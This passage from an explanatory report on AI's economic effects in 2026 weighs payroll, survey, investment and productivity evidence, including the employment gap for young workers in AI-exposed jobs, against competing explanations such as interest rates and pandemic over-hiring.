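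Todd's misses are also less independent than they look in the long table. Faster improvement in models raises scores on mathematics tests, scores on programming tests and METR's time horizon at the same time, so a forecaster who missed that improvement would miss all three. Todd says his early forecasts went wrong mostly because he expected progress to fall back partway to the slower trend from before 2024. But he may have been too optimistic about the revenue of the leading AI companies, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

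### Why this does not show that growth forecasts were too low

Most of the same forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026) reports that most studies of the whole economy find limited evidence of a significant effect on productivity so far. Forecasters can badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about growth, because growth also depends on the tasks AI can't do and on how quickly firms reorganise.

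Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make a tenth of all work ten times faster, but AI makes it 100 times faster. If tasks are strict complements, output rises by 11% instead of 10%. An error about how many tasks AI can do, or how many people use it for them, would matter much more. So the 5.7% figure for work tasks is more relevant to growth than the 94% score on FrontierMath.

Revenue is a closer measure of economic value than a test score, but AI revenue is still small. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so $100 billion of revenue is less than 0.1% of it. If customers gained three times what they paid, their net benefit would be $200 billion, or about 0.17% of world output. That is well below Acemoglu's 0.66%, the lowest of the forecasts. Some of the revenue replaces spending on older software and freelancers, and some of the benefit, such as a chatbot's help with homework, never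 appears in GDP.

The record gives more reason to doubt Acemoglu's estimate than to expect 30% growth. If the ratio of benefits to spending stayed the same, revenue would need to rise about fourfold for the net gain to reach Acemoglu's 0.66%. Combined revenue was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so that could happen in 2027 if the pace held. Growth of 30% would require AI to take over physical and personal work as well, and its success in mathematics and software is little evidence of when that will happen.

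## Jobs, productivity and investment figures in 2026

By late 2026 AI had clearly raised investment in the US and may have reduced hiring of young office workers. Total employment and productivity had changed little, although the best models could do far more than the best models a year earlier. The figures on young workers come closest to measuring automation directly, because researchers can sort jobs by how much of the work AI could do.

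### The 19% gap among young American workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's O*NET tasks are to automation by language models. Software development is among the most exposed occupations, and construction is among the least.

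Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young people held 19% fewer exposed jobs than they would have if those jobs had grown like the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 held in 2022). Older workers show no comparable gap.

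The 19% is a shortfall against a comparison group, so it overstates the fall in employment. It may also overstate the number of jobs lost. A graduate who takes a warehouse job because they can't find work as a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the move counts twice.

The gap is also too small to show up in total employment. Exposed occupations held 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, so a shortfall of 21 per 100 exposed jobs equals about 12% of the group's employment. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is below about 1.2% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

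Employment of young people fell behind in the most exposed jobs because firms hired fewer of them. Dismissals and resignations among young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay shows little difference between the two groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether the AI substitutes for a person's work (roughly, automation) or complements it (roughly, assistance). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use and on total use at once. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% lower growth among 26- to 30-year-olds. This gap nearly disappeared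 at older ages. Workers in their forties had slightly faster employment growth in occupations with more complementary use.

This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but the index records what Claude's users do, and those users may not work in the occupation concerned. For example, someone who asks Claude to translate a letter may never have hired a translator.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

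Critics have offered several other explanations, including interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) are among those who point to rates, and they call the diagnosis of AI as the cause flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Adjusting for that sensitivity barely changed the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, which went from 17.9% to 17.8%. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected offices. However, the gap kept widening after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

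Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting for it. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks large technology companies that blame AI for layoffs are using it as an excuse. The payroll data do show a boom, with young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rising by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It was back at its old relative level by November 2022, then fell about 17 points further.

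A correction to over-hiring could overshoot, because a firm that hired too many 22-year-olds in 2021 still employs many of them at 27, when they no longer count as young, and may need few new recruits for years. But then workers in their late twenties should have done unusually well in exposed jobs, and they did slightly worse than their peers in other jobs. Dropping computer occupations barely changes the result, so over-hiring of programmers can't explain it.

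Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and disrupted schooling during the pandemic might have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18% difference shrinks to 9%. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, it shrinks from 19% to 6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

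But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. Young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations with few graduates, which a decline in degree quality can't explain.

Researchers also have not settled how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link was much weaker after controlling for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found the link.

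### Other data and other countries

The ADP payroll sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13% in the ADP records but 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5% to a slight advantage for exposed workers, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the two sources.

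The payroll data and the survey show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23% and 21% respectively. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the government had also changed how it weights the survey. The gap is therefore well supported for white-collar industries, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain.

Two foreign studies show how much the choice of comparison matters. In November 2026, the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, published an indicator covering 140 occupations, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study of hiring up to August.

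| Study | Ages | Exposed jobs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | 22–25 | Employment fell 11% | Rose 10% in less exposed jobs |
| ifo Institute, Germany, in Infobae | 20–24 | Full-time employment fell 14% | Rose 1.8% in exposed jobs at all ages |
| Statistics Canada, in HeadTopics | 15–29 | Hiring rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0% | Fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in low-exposure jobs |

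The German result for young people resembles the American one, but total employment in exposed German occupations grew while it fell 6.4% in the least exposed ones. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, sees no general loss of jobs to AI, though he thinks beginners may be among the first to feel its effects.

In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs with more exposure, according to one study. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the study, said that tariffs, immigration and the economy's recovery from the pandemic make AI's effect hard to isolate. In coding jobs the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so Mehdi suspects some firms are still correcting for over-hiring.

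The Canadian result is weaker evidence against the American one than it looks. The large gap in the American payroll data is confined to ages 22 to 25, while the Canadian group runs from 15 to 29 and so includes many people to whom it wouldn't apply. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more difficulty finding work since 2019, three years before ChatGPT, while the rate at which workers lose or leave their jobs has stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed occupations. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes part of the deterioration for young Canadians to a slowing economy.

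The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It adds that some trends could be linked to AI.

Eurofound, an EU agency, sorted occupations in all 27 member states by how much people actually use AI in them and found no disproportionate effect on the young. After 2022 the hiring rate fell by 11% for people aged 15 to 29 and by 13% for those aged 30 to 49, and the slowdown in the occupations that use AI most was similar for both groups. But the data end in 2025, and the gap between younger and older workers in the United States has widened since then.

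AI probably accounts for some of the decline in junior hiring in white-collar industries, but no study has shown how much. In a 2026 summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet give a definite answer.

### Why data centres have added only 0.3% to GDP

AI's effect on investment is much larger. Americans now spend about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this spending had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

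Furman's simulation uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, a set of 284 equations for households, firms, trade and financial markets. He compares the economy with and without the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. That extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP.

The effect is small because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000 and so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Furman assumes 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, with a share of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation the Fed also raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which discourages housebuilding and other investment.

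Higher share prices have added about as much to GDP as the data-centre building boom, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Seven companies that are building data centres account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Together, the building boom and higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

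This boosts demand but doesn't show whether AI makes workers more productive. It could also reverse. Furman calculates that an end to both booms would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. He cautions that his figures come from one model, which mostly extrapolates from past patterns.

### How much of the productivity growth comes from AI

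US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

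Growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019, and most of that period came before generative AI was in wide use. The faster quarter is weak evidence of a change, because the government revised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

If productivity had kept growing at 1.5%, it would now be almost 5% lower than it is. In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019 (冯). That would be about a tenth of the gain over the old trend. By November he could see signs of AI in the productivity figures "if you squint", but called them "debatable and not large".

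Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They think the pickup probably reflects causes that were already at work before generative AI spread, though they expect AI to have large effects later.

To find the source of growth, economists split labour productivity into parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + the effect of a more skilled workforce

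If capital earns 40% of income and each worker has 5% more equipment, output per hour rises by 2% without any better technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of total factor productivity (TFP) that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, this measure grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose about 2.5%. Mihov calculates that TFP contributed nothing to labour productivity gains in 2024 and 2025 and fell in 2026.

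This doesn't quite rule out a gain from AI. A data centre counts as capital when it is built, which may be long before customers use it fully, so heavy investment can push measured TFP down for a while. The TFP calculation also attributes part of the gain to capital when AI raises output through the computers it runs on.

Some economists do see an effect of AI in the economy-wide figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas changed his mind to this view in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the productivity data. Annual productivity growth has since slowed from about 2.5% to 2.1%, which gives his reading little support.

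### What firms report

Surveys of firms can show effects that are too small for national statistics. For *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, central banks in the US, Britain and Germany and Australia's Macquarie University put the same questions to nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers. They ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of the firms used AI. Yet about eight in ten executives said it had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity, according to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*

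A French survey gives nearly the same result. Genre and Parpais (2026) report responses from about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, which the Banque de France surveyed in spring 2026. Of these firms, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of the users had seen productivity gains, so about 21% of all firms had seen a gain and about eight in ten had not. The most common obstacle to using AI more, named by 38% of firms, was a lack of uses for it. The firms expect larger productivity gains and moderate job losses over the next three years.

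Estimates of the share of firms that use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used it at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. Much of the gap between this and the 69% figure probably comes from the many very small American businesses, each of which counts as much as a bank. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work involves AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow.

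The executives in that survey reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure, much as the programmers in METR's first trial had. Most of the gains seem to have come from new products and extra sales, and little from cutting costs. This may be one reason AI has affected employment so little, since a firm that uses AI to sell more has no need to cut jobs.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Most have yet to use AI on a large scale. Some are less productive for now, because they employ people to work out how to use it but have not yet gained from that work. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Economists call a loss followed by a gain a J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

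If a tenth of the economy became 10% more productive and another fifth became 2% less productive, the total gain would be 0.6% (1% minus 0.4%), close to Furman's estimate of AI's contribution. A few firms can therefore become much more productive with little effect on the national figure.

### Why capable AI and flat statistics can coexist

Firms hand over few tasks to AI completely. Krass describes a study in which workers judged the output of 40 language models on text tasks from their own occupations. Depending on the kind of job, 47% to 73% of the results were good enough to use without changes. Someone still has to find the ones that weren't, so AI mostly assists workers or automates tasks with a person checking every result. Martin Fleming, an economist who worked on the study, says partial automation is "pervasive" while full automation is limited to relatively few tasks.

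The Anthropic Economic Index shows that occupations with the highest share of automated requests also use Claude the most. The average occupation in that group accounts for 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% in the group with the lowest share. If automation spread to more occupations, the fall in junior hiring might spread too.

Companies can buy an AI subscription much faster than they can reorganise their work around it. Fortune (2026) reports that Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed expected the flat productivity figures, because factories also took decades to reorganise around electricity. The delay may be shorter for AI, since its customers do not need new buildings. Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest general purpose technology, meaning an invention, like electricity, with uses almost everywhere. Earlier general purpose technologies eventually sped up productivity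 growth.

Some of the gains may also go unmeasured. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line for AI, so its effect has to be inferred from industry data. Improvements in quality are especially hard to measure. If a law firm writes a more thorough contract for the same fee, measured output doesn't rise.

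Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If statisticians treat a better program as the same program at a higher price, they record the improvement as inflation. This measurement problem can't explain most of the missing growth, because it also affected earlier technologies, and the recent gap between AI's abilities and its measured effect is very large.

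The data also predate the newest models. The executives in the international survey answered before February 2026, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about tenfold since then. The largest jump came in November, after the period covered by the latest payroll and productivity figures. Even if firms had adopted the new models immediately, no published statistic would reflect it yet. Furman thinks firms use only a small part of what current models can do, so productivity would keep rising for a while even if AI stopped improving.

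### Which figures would move first

If automation were spreading, hiring would probably fall before employment did. Firms can cut staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, and new recruits are the easiest to do without. Mehdi chose hiring and separation rates for the Canadian study because they can give early signs of changes in employment. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which they now update every month, would show whether the employment gap was reaching workers in their late twenties and thirties. That would be stronger evidence of automation than a wider gap at ages 22 to 25, because experienced workers have so far served as the group unaffected by AI.

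Company surveys should show the effects next. The share of firms reporting productivity gains, about a fifth in early 2026, should rise before the national figures do, and those gains should start to come from lower costs as well as extra sales.

Productivity would rise first in the industries that use AI most. If software, finance and professional services together made up a fifth of the economy and became 5% more productive in a year, national productivity would rise by 1%, which would be easy to see over several quarters. The same gain in an industry that makes up 2% of GDP would add only 0.1%. That is less than the recent revision to a single quarter's data, which changed the level of productivity by almost 0.2%.

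Labour's share of output is a less reliable sign of automation. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reports. Automation would lower it by shifting income to the owners of machines and software. Real hourly pay rose only 1.0% over the year while productivity rose 2.1%, but many things besides AI can hold pay back.

Layoffs would probably be the last figure to change, and perhaps suddenly. They were little changed in September, at about 1.6 million a month. In a discussion on 12 November, Furman said he feared that firms could lay people off in a recession and not hire them back, according to International Business Times UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Until then, firms that could manage with fewer people may keep them.
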